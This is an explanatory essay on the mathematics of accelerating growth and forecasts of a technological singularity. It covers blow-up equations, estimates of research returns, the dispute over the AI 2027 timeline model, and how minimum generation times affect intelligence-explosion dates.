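# Accelerating growth and the time left before a technological singularity

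## What the question means and which growth laws it depends on

A technological singularity is a hypothetical moment after which technical progress runs too fast for people to foresee or follow, usually because machines have taken over designing better machines. The idea draws on models of accelerating growth. In some of these models, a quantity such as computing speed or AI ability grows ever faster and passes every finite level before a fixed date. One would expect acceleration to bring that date nearer, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the Singularity "moves closer as we accelerate". Yet some people who follow AI report that time seems to slow as a large change approaches, and forecast dates for milestones often slip to later years. The question is how a process that only speeds up could leave more time before its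 end point, or make that time feel longer.

### Three claims about the time left

Someone who says that the time to a singularity stretches out may mean any of these:

1. The calendar time left grows: a model that left 1,000 days in January leaves 1,100 days in June, although nobody has changed the model or its data.
2. The calendar time left shrinks, but ever more progress or experience fits into it: on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's reckoning, as Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, restates it, the pace of the year 2000 would pack the technical achievements of the whole twentieth century into twenty years.
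3. The date people forecast keeps moving later: a forecaster who says "within thirty years" in 1993 and again in 2003 has moved the date from 2023 to 2033.

Vinge knew that a forecast of "thirty years" can keep sliding forward. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge gave calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

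One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that an event will happen in 2040. A forecaster expects it in 2035 when asked in 2026, and in 2041 when asked in 2030. Between the two forecasts, the true remaining time fell from fourteen years to ten, while the forecaster's estimate of it rose from nine years to eleven. The claims also need different evidence. Whether the days left can increase depends on the growth equation. How much fits into a day depends on what one counts, such as doublings, inventions or thoughts. Drift in forecast dates is a fact about forecasters, and can be checked by comparing old forecasts.

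### Four growth laws

Linear growth adds the same amount in every time step, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In double-exponential growth the exponent grows exponentially, so with the numbers in the table below, each level is the square of the one before. In hyperbolic growth the percentage growth rate rises as a power of the current level, and the curve runs to infinity at a finite date, which modellers write as t*. In the table, all four start at 2, and the hyperbola's t* is at step 5.

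| Time step | Linear | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 65,536 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 64 | about 4.3 billion | no value |

The hyperbola looks like the least remarkable column for most of the period, and it catches up with the straight line only at step 4. It then reaches 100 at step 4.9 and 1,000 at step 4.99, and it grows without limit as it approaches step 5. The double-exponential column is far larger for almost the whole period, but it has a finite value at step 5 and at every later step.

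Doubling time, the time the next doubling takes, is a convenient way to compare such curves. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten of Princeton CITP, gives two everyday examples: a bank balance that grows 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23. In exponential growth the doubling time stays constant. In the hyperbolic column the first doubling takes 2.5 steps, the next 1.25 and the one after that 0.625. The doubling time also shrinks in the double-exponential column, which has no last date, so a shrinking doubling time does not by itself prove that a last date exists.

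A single equation covers the linear, exponential and hyperbolic cases:

dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε)

A is the level, dA/dt is the amount A gains per unit of time, and c is a positive constant that scales the growth rate. The shape of the growth curve depends on the growth exponent ε (epsilon). Growth is linear at ε = −1 and exponential at ε = 0. Any ε above zero produces a finite-time blow-up, meaning that A exceeds every finite level before a finite time t*. The time left until t* depends on c, ε and the starting level of A.

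Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of c·A^ε, so ε determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the level. With ε = 1, doubling the level doubles the growth rate. With ε = 0.5, the level must rise fourfold to double the growth rate, and with ε = 0.1 it must rise 1,024-fold, though even that curve has a t*.

The philosopher Toby Ord works through many such laws in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he writes r for 1 + ε. Even a tiny change in ε around zero can determine whether growth has an end date. At ε = −0.001 the level rises roughly as the thousandth power of time with no end date, but at ε = +0.001 there is one. Double-exponential growth is faster than exponential and slower than hyperbolic, and no value of ε produces it. Its equation has A·log(A) on the right-hand side, and log(A) grows more slowly than any positive power of A.

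The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed a simple mechanism that would make ε positive. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that every fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-running pattern of improvement in computer chips. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed increases at a rate proportional to its square, and ε is 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), Moravec recalled his surprise that just changing the exponent on the level from 1 to 2 produced a singularity.

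In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) also derive ε = 1 for population, but in a different way. They assume that births come from pairs of people, and the number of possible pairs rises as the square of the population. For world economic output, they assume that growth depends on output times population and that population is roughly the square root of output, which gives ε = 0.5.

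Recent models of AI research borrow from the economics of ideas, where the sign of ε is an open question. In Ord's summary of this work, ε equals λ − β. λ measures how much extra researchers help when working at the same time, and is at most 1 because people duplicate one another's efforts. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If AI systems do the research and the supply of computing hardware stays fixed, more efficient software amounts to more researchers, and a blow-up follows if λ is larger than β. Ord cautions that A in these models is the efficiency of AI software, so the equation describes a blow-up in the amount of AI labour and does not directly describe how intelligent any one system becomes.

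### What "singularity" means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Mathematicians call this kind, where the curve goes to infinity, a pole. Bellina and colleagues define a singularity in growth over time similarly, as a quantity tending to infinity as time approaches a finite value t*. The function does not exist beyond t*, so the model cannot be used to predict what happens afterward.

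Futurists have used the word more loosely. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stan Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann in the 1950s, about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The idea of a feedback loop came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument doesn't require anything to become infinite. Vinge adopted Good's feedback loop and emphasized the limits of foresight, describing the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw superhuman intelligence as the essence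 of the event and thought that fast progress without it would bring only a glut of technical riches.

Kurzweil's version is harder to define mathematically. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) expected machine intelligence to match human intelligence within 25 years and then far exceed it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his date for the Singularity as 2045, traces the name to the point where a function goes to infinity, and describes his "law of accelerating returns" as an exponential trend. That trend is inconsistent with the origin of the name, because an exponential function has no point where it goes to infinity.

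Kurzweil seems not to have wanted a growth law with a vertical asymptote. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the powers of technology as expanding "at an exponential pace". In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he puts the universe's capacity for intelligence at about 10^90 calculations per second, which is finite but might look infinite to people today. Ord also found a 2003 exchange in which Kurzweil preferred the A·log(A) law to anything with a vertical asymptote, because a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge. Some current writers use "singularity" without the mathematics. Faster, Please!'s *Are we just 18 months away from everything* uses it to mean a period of economic growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail.

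Felten objects to the literal reading because he knows of no theoretical basis for it and because, he says, virtually nothing, natural or human, grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed the history in the comments below the post. He wrote that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, then at 0.1% and then at 1%. Christiano also did not expect growth rates to keep rising forever, but he thought faster-than-exponential growth could last for a very long time before it stopped.

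That is close to how modellers treat t*. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity at t*. The usual view is that some limiting effect, too small to notice at first, comes to dominate and bends the curve away from the hyperbola before then. People already accept this of exponentials, which often turn out to be the early part of an S-curve. A hyperbola that fits for only a few years might still cover many orders of magnitude of ability, and Ord would count it a success if it fit better than equally simple curves over that range. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) makes a related argument, citing the physicist Sergei Kapitza's model of population growth as a blow-up law that was precise for a limited interval.

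Physicists likewise take a pole in a model to mean that something the model leaves out must take over before that point. On this reading, the model could hold until t* at the latest. Other writers, many of them in the field known as Big History, take t* as the date of a coming transition in human affairs. Bellina and colleagues are sceptical of both uses. They grant that a real system will probably slow down as it runs short of resources, but their equations contain no resource limits, so t* cannot show when the slowdown will start. This seems right, even when a hyperbola fits the data well.

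### What the curves measure

The growth law a quantity follows can depend on the scale used to measure it. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but exponentially on the underlying scale of odds, because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. Taking base-2 logarithms of the table above turns the exponential column into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the double-exponential column into an ordinary exponential. The hyperbola still diverges at t*, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. The choice of scale therefore affects whether growth counts as "faster than exponential" more than it affects whether growth has a singularity.

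A common measure of AI ability is the time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it predicts a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times skilled people on most of its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and relates each model's success rate to those times. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot give reliable values above 16 hours.

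METR also compared growth laws on these data and found that, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The comparison excludes most models from the past two years, and the original paper already said that the trend might have sped up since 2024.

A time horizon that grows hyperbolically could become infinite without any physical quantity becoming infinite. Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures, which goes to infinity when a machine stops making mistakes. A model with an infinite time horizon would complete tasks like those in METR's suite with perfect reliability, however long they were. It could still be worse than a person at learning on the job or from few examples.

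## How much calendar time a blow-up model leaves

In the exact solution of dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε), A becomes infinite on a fixed date for any ε above zero. The time left before that date falls by one day per day, even as growth speeds up. The claim that the calendar time left grows is therefore false in any model with fixed parameters and a finite blow-up date.

### Solving the equation

It is easiest to follow the quantity A^(−ε), which falls towards zero as A rises towards infinity. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

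−ε·A^(−ε−1)·dA/dt

Putting c·A^(1+ε) in place of dA/dt cancels every power of A and leaves −ε·c, a constant. So A^(−ε) falls in a straight line from its starting value:

A(t)^(−ε) = A₀^(−ε) − ε·c·t

Here A₀ is the level at the start. The line hits zero at t = 1/(ε·c·A₀^ε), and A goes to infinity there. One can restart the calculation from any later level A, which leaves 1/(ε·c·A^ε). Writing g for the current percentage growth rate, c·A^ε, gives a short formula:

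remaining time = 1/(ε·g)

If ε = 0.5 and the growth rate is 20% a year, the formula gives 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 years until the singularity. Five years later, the growth rate is 40%, with 5 years left. With one year left, it is 200%. Growth has sped up tenfold, but the date has not changed because the formula already includes all future acceleration. Vinge's remark that the Singularity moves closer as we accelerate is therefore true in this model only in the sense that time is passing.

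Ord's argument for this result covers any equation in which dA/dt depends only on A, not just the power law. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by dA/dt at that level, and adding up these times from the present level to infinity gives the remaining time. If the total is finite, it falls by one day with each day that passes.

The number of days left can therefore rise only if something in the model changes. If someone measures growth again in the example above and gets 15% instead of 20%, the remaining time rises from 10 years to 13.3 because of the new measurement, then starts falling again.

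### The same result in doublings

Let T be the remaining time now. The remaining time is proportional to A^(−ε), so when A doubles, the remaining time shrinks to 2^(−ε)·T. The doubling therefore takes (1 − 2^(−ε))·T. The next doubling starts with less time remaining, so it takes 2^(−ε) times as long as this one.

If the first doubling takes d and each one takes q = 2^(−ε) times as long as the last, the total is a geometric series:

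d + d·q + d·q² + … = d/(1 − q)

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because each takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. For the hyperbola in the earlier table of growth laws, ε is 1 and q is one half, so all its doublings take 5 steps in total. If the doublings instead took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, they would also get shorter, but their total time would grow without limit.

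The sum also shows that the remaining time is always 1/(1 − q) times as long as the next doubling. Someone who knows ε and the length of the next doubling can therefore calculate the date of the singularity without knowing A.

### Nineteen months from a 4.5-month doubling

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to a future in which AI systems do all AI research. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the paper, A is the quality of AI software, ε is 0.39 and the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 0.76 times as long.

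In the model, progress would be ten times as fast as today after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine for simplicity gives about 17 months. After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, redid the calculation with less rounding and summed the whole series. The first nine doublings take 17.3 months and all later doublings take another 1.7, for a total of 19.0 months.

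| Doubling | Length in months | Months left when it begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.50 | 19.0 |
| 2nd | 3.43 | 14.5 |
| 3rd | 2.62 | 11.1 |
| 5th | 1.53 | 6.4 |
| 7th | 0.89 | 3.8 |
| 9th | 0.52 | 2.2 |
| 10th | 0.39 | 1.7 |

In every row, the time left is about 4.22 times the length of the doubling. A government that needed twelve months to prepare would have to start while a doubling still took at least 2.84 months, which in this example means within the first seven months. (With randomly timed improvements, the single date becomes a spread of dates.)

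The nineteen months start on the day AI research becomes fully automated, not today. Chan and colleagues assume that software will still be improving at its recent pace on that day. They cite Anthropic's figure that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. They also point out that the equation, which reaches infinity in month nineteen, has to fail before then because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

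### Why the same inputs also give 16.65 months

When growth is accelerating, a "doubling time of 4.5 months" can mean two things. It can mean the time A actually takes to double, which is the meaning used to calculate the 19.0 months above. It can also mean the time A would take to double if its current growth rate stayed constant.

Under that second meaning, g is ln(2)/4.5, or about 15.4% a month, and the formula 1/(ε·g) gives 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months. Because the growth rate rises during the first doubling, that doubling takes only 3.94 months. Multiplying 3.94 by 4.22 also gives 16.65 months. For the first doubling to take a full 4.5 months, growth has to start lower, at about 13.5% a month.

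Li and colleagues set out both conventions and a third, in which the growth rate is 1/4.5 per month and the blow-up comes after 11.54 months. All three are algebraically valid. The 4.5 months come from Chan and colleagues, who took the figure from estimates of how fast software improvements alone make AI training more efficient. Such estimates describe a past trend, so reading the figure as a growth rate seems at least as natural as reading it as the length of one future doubling. This choice alone can shift a calendar date calculated from a doubling time by more than two months.

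### Where the equation comes from

Chan and colleagues start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the effective amount of research labour. As before, λ is the returns to extra researchers and β is the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ord traces this approach to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. With a constant number of human researchers and β above zero, the equation cannot even sustain exponential growth. In Jones's model, technology grows exponentially because the population does.

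Under full automation with a fixed supply of computing power, the research workforce grows in proportion to A, so E = k·A for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the blow-up equation with c = k^λ and ε = λ − β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contains the same derivation and gives the condition for hyperbolic growth as λ/β > 1.

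The step E = k·A is easy to justify if A means efficiency at running AI systems, but harder if A means efficiency at training them, because more efficient training yields more capable systems instead of more copies. In that case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could underestimate the effect of greater capability, because a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

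### What the estimates of λ and β rest on

The values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 are averages over three subfields of AI research, which Chan and colleagues took from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central estimates of λ/β in the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values below 1, for which the model has no blow-up date.

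A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Ord's version of the model caps λ at 1. Past data may determine only the ratio of λ to β. If research labour and software quality both grew at steady rates, the equation requires only that λ times the growth rate of labour equal β times the growth rate of quality. Lowering λ to 1 would then require lowering β too. Keeping the ratio at 1.386 gives β = 0.72 and ε = 0.28, and the blow-up comes after about 26 months instead of 19. Leaving β at 1.01 would make ε slightly negative. The ratio λ/β determines whether the model has a blow-up date, but the date itself also depends on the separate values of λ and β.

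The data behind the ratio are also indirect. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field. This method misses progress from neighbouring fields if the field is defined too narrowly, and counts irrelevant people if it is defined too broadly. Existing estimates also measure the efficiency of training AI systems, but the efficiency of running them corresponds more directly to the size of an automated workforce.

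The most serious problem seems to be that computing power grew quickly while software improved, so some of the apparent return to research may have come from more computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels. If returns depend on growing compute in this way, λ/β would be lower than the historical estimates in a period when AI companies' computing power grew slowly. An automated summary below the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Ho and Whitfill's essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives one calculation in which compute bottlenecks cut the returns to about a third, below 1. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and better tools for using it, and including these could raise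 λ/β.

Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, but the example above starts at about 13.5% a month.

### How far the date moves with ε

The time left is 1/(ε·g), so lowering ε by a given amount delays the date more than raising it by the same amount brings it forward. The table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and changes only ε.

| ε | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Months to blow-up |
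|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 67.2 |
| 0.28 | 0.82 | 25.6 |
| 0.39 | 0.76 | 19.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 10.6 |

Raising ε from 0.39 to 0.8 brings the blow-up forward by about eight months. Lowering it to 0.1 delays the blow-up by four years, and the delay grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If the 4.5 months is read as a growth rate, the time left is 64.9 months for an ε of 0.1 and 8.1 months for an ε of 0.8. Lowering λ from 1.40 to 1.11, with β unchanged, would reduce ε to 0.1, and the evidence on λ is far too imprecise to rule out the lower value.

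### The AI 2027 growth curve

The best-known dispute about a curve of this kind concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, which gave the modelling behind the scenario's dates, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extended METR's trend in time horizons, with the horizon starting at 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and doubling every 4.5 months.

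They were unsure whether that doubling time would stay constant. Lifland put a 45% probability on it staying constant, 45% on it shrinking and 10% on it lengthening, while Jurkovic put 50%, 40% and 10% on the same outcomes. In the shrinking case, "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". The model used this 10% figure, although a graph caption in the main scenario gives 15%.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, q is 0.9 and ε is 0.152. The doublings then take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so a curve that starts in March 2025 reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic followed the curve only up to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need, for which Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was 10 years.

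The nearby blow-up still affects the forecast, because it makes the choice of threshold matter much less. Ten years of work is 80 times as long as 1.5 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the time horizon takes another 28 months to grow by that factor. On the shrinking curve it takes less than 8. (Both figures leave out the model's later adjustments, such as the extra speed from AI systems helping with AI research.)

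In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published a critique of the model. One objection was that the curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon, even a nanosecond. When a reader reran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median was 2035. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that defends imperfect forecasting models, accepts that the curve goes to infinity within a few years "regardless of your starting point".

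The arithmetic is right, but the blow-up equation itself is not at fault. With c and ε held constant, a lower starting level means slower growth. A time horizon of 15 nanoseconds on the same curve would have a doubling time of about 16 years, and the blow-up would be correspondingly further away. The starting level stops mattering only when the modeller assigns the same 4.5-month doubling time to every starting level. One can defend the 10% figure as a judgement about AI systems in early 2025, not about horizons of nanoseconds, but it then needs support from evidence about that period.

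titotal thought that this support was missing. The forecasters had given the 10% no range of uncertainty, although few numbers in the model mattered more. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data and found almost no difference in how well they fitted. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months in that year.

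The forecasters replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They conceded several errors, including one in the code that models how AI speeds up AI research, which alone had made the median about nine months earlier. Correcting all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median on the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

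They still defended the shape of the curve. They called their original thinking underdeveloped, but said that 45% had been too little weight for accelerating growth. Their main argument is that an AI system much more capable than people in general would beat them at tasks of every length, and so would have an infinite time horizon. The time horizon can only become infinite with a finite amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) if it grows faster than exponentially. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on the same skills of planning and correcting mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less new ability than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

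titotal had already disputed both points. Training material is much scarcer for year-long projects than for short tasks, which could make the later doublings harder. And METR grades an AI system on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person. If success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, the time horizon stays finite even for a system that outperforms everyone. *Timelines Forecast* had itself raised this doubt.

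The argument from infinite horizons is a serious reason to expect acceleration at some stage, but it does not support 10% over any other figure. The blow-up would come 90 months after the start if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and 30 months after the start if each took 15% less. The argument also concerns growth relative to effective compute, so predicting a calendar date requires a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow.

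AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced the original. It moved the group's median date for full automation of coding about three to five years later, mainly because it treats the automation of AI research differently. It still has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and a reader who tried the model called that setting crucial in a comment below titotal's critique.

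## Accelerating growth that never reaches a singularity

The singularity dates calculated so far all assume that the growth rate rises as a power of the level. Under other equations, a quantity's growth rate can keep rising, and the quantity can overtake every exponential, yet still be finite on every future day, so accelerating growth alone does not imply a singularity date.

### The blow-up condition

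The general growth law is dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of growth at level A. As before, adding up the time for each small gain, from the present level A₀ to infinity, gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

The curve has a singularity only if this total is finite, a requirement Ord calls the blow-up condition. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero all the way up, because growth stops at any level where the speed is zero.

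| f(A) | Time to climb from A₀ to A | Time to climb to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| A | ln A − ln A₀ | infinite |
| A·log A | ln(ln A) − ln(ln A₀) | infinite |
| A^(1+ε) | (A₀^(−ε) − A^(−ε))/ε | 1/(ε·A₀^ε) |

With f(A) = A·log A and a starting value of 2, A doubles a thousand times in the first 6.9 time units and a million times in the first 13.8. The nth doubling takes roughly 1/n of a time unit, and the sum of these times has no upper limit.

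This law is very close to the border, since A·(log A)² already gives a finite total time. Ord thinks A·log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other's work. He still thinks this would require a narrow set of conditions. Growth would follow a different law if researchers duplicated slightly more effort or if ideas got slightly harder to find.

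The condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, which nobody can measure. If A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it grows as e^(0.05t²), which is finite on every date, even though the first few months look like the start of a hyperbola. Similarly, if f(A) equals A² up to one million and a million times A from there on, growth ends up exponential, but no measurement below one million could distinguish this law from a true hyperbola. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, data from a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a coming singularity. He would still count rising returns as some evidence for one.

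### Why the rounds must get shorter

In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back immediately, but in AI research the feedback comes in rounds, as one system helps to build a successor, which then helps to build the next. The generation time is the length of one full round. Ord compares these rounds to the feedback between a loudspeaker and a microphone 30 metres away, where the volume climbs in steps about a tenth of a second apart because the sound has to cross the gap each time. Steps that short hardly matter, but rounds of AI development can last months or years.

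If A starts at 1 and gains A² in each round, its values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and so on. Under the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one time unit. If each round lasts one time unit, A has only reached 2 by then. It grows double-exponentially but never reaches a singularity, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite sum. The same holds if A gains e^A in each round, or follows any other rule with finite gains, as long as no round can take less than some fixed minimum time.

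Growth has a vertical asymptote only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, so bigger gains cannot produce one if the generation times shrink too slowly.

His examples show that whether a process reaches a singularity depends little on how fast it grows. In the first process, the nth round takes 1/n of a time unit and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a time unit and adds 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. If both start at 1, then after about 2.1 time units the first has reached a number with 620 digits, while the second has gained about 2 and is still almost a hundred time units from its singularity.

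Generation time, the length of each round, is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose every round takes six months, and A doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second and grows sixteenfold in the third. The average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 and then to 1.5, as it would on the way to a singularity. But the number of doublings per round rises from one to two to four, so each round still adds six months to the total, and A never reaches a singularity if the pattern continues. A report that doubling times have halved twice is therefore not enough to tell whether growth is heading for a singularity.

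Ord retells an early example, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, of a generation time that shrinks fast enough to produce a singularity. If computers do the research that doubles their own speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Comparisons with nuclear chain reactions often leave out this timing. *Why AI may not foom*, an older forum post, criticised the chain-reaction model of self-improvement partly because it offers little insight into the time scale.

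The length of a round of AI research depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates that a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades, better pretraining takes months, and a change to the scaffold, the software around a model, can take seconds. The rounds that take seconds improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that kept rewriting its own scaffold without changing the underlying model would probably run out of improvements. Training can also get faster, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum at some point. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

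### What a fixed delay does

The obvious objection is that research does not proceed in tidy rounds. Thousands of improvements overlap, and a company does not wait for one to finish before starting the next. Li and colleagues analyse a model without rounds, in which progress is continuous but each improvement takes a fixed time D to reach the AI workforce:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·(k·A(t−D))^λ

As before, λ measures the returns to extra researchers and β measures the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That difficulty depends on the current level of A, but the workforce depends on what A was D months ago.

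With B = A^β, the equation simplifies to

dB/dt = C·B(t−D)^(λ/β)

where C is a constant. During any period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values from the previous period, which are already fixed and finite. B therefore gains a finite amount in that period, then another finite amount in the next, and so on. No value of λ/β can produce a blow-up, however large it is, and no delay is too short to prevent one. A version with randomly timed improvements does not blow up either.

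If λ/β is above 1, growth is still double-exponential in the long run, with the logarithm of A multiplied by λ/β in each period of length D. With a three-month delay and the λ/β of 1.386 used earlier, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. A system at a thousand times some baseline would reach about a million times that baseline 6.4 months later, and about a trillion times after another 6.4 months.

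The proof applies only if the whole AI workforce has to wait before benefiting from each improvement. Li and colleagues point out that it does not cover a system with an additional channel of immediate feedback, and even a small channel can matter. If a tenth of the workforce benefits from every improvement at once, growth is at least as fast as in the undelayed equation with c multiplied by 0.1^λ, or about 0.04 for a λ of 1.40. That equation still has a blow-up date, though it could be up to 25 times as far away. The outcome therefore depends on whether some kind of immediate improvement can continue indefinitely on its own. Ord's argument about scaffolds is a reason to doubt that it can, but he offers it as a judgement, not a proof.

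### How much a minimum changes

In the example with a first doubling of 4.5 months, each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the last. If each round of the loop produces one doubling and no round can take less than a month, the lengths of the first six doublings don't change, since the sixth takes 1.16 months. The seventh would have taken 0.89 months but instead takes a full month, as does every later one.

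| Level of A, relative to the start | Months with no minimum | Months with a 3-day minimum | Months with a 1-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 times (6 doublings) | 15.2 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 512 times (9 doublings) | 17.3 | 17.3 | 18.2 |
| 1,024 times (10 doublings) | 17.7 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| about a million times (20 doublings) | 18.9 | 19.2 | 29.2 |
| about a billion times (30 doublings) | 19.0 | 20.2 | 39.2 |
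| infinity | 19.0 | never | never |

The minimum removes the singularity, but it delays the ninth doubling by less than a month and the tenth by about six weeks. Someone preparing for a 500-fold improvement in AI software would plan for nearly the same date with or without the minimum.

A minimum doubling time can prevent progress from ever reaching milestones defined by speed. With a one-month minimum, progress can never be more than 4.5 times as fast as at the start, so the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated would never happen. A longer minimum would also delay milestones defined by level. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first nine would take 28.9 months. A minimum close to today's generation times would therefore change the forecast a great deal, while a minimum of a few days would hardly change it.

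Ord expects something like this pattern if an intelligence explosion happens at all. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It speeds up as automation shortens the generation time, then becomes exponential again at a much faster rate once that time stops falling. Eventually the level itself reaches a ceiling. The available training data, the type of chip or the type of algorithm might set that ceiling well below any limit on intelligence as such.

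An older objection is that growth will hit a ceiling. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, who argued that a computer able to design faster computers would speed up progress only for a while, because there are limits to how big computers can be and how fast they can run. The paper responds that physical limits exist but leave plenty of room for progress. Both can be right, because a ceiling far above today's level would prevent infinite growth but could still allow an intelligence explosion before growth reached it.

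Ord does not present the lack of an asymptote as reassuring. If automation only made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that AI systems improving their successors would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the "probably".

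### Is the singularity always near?

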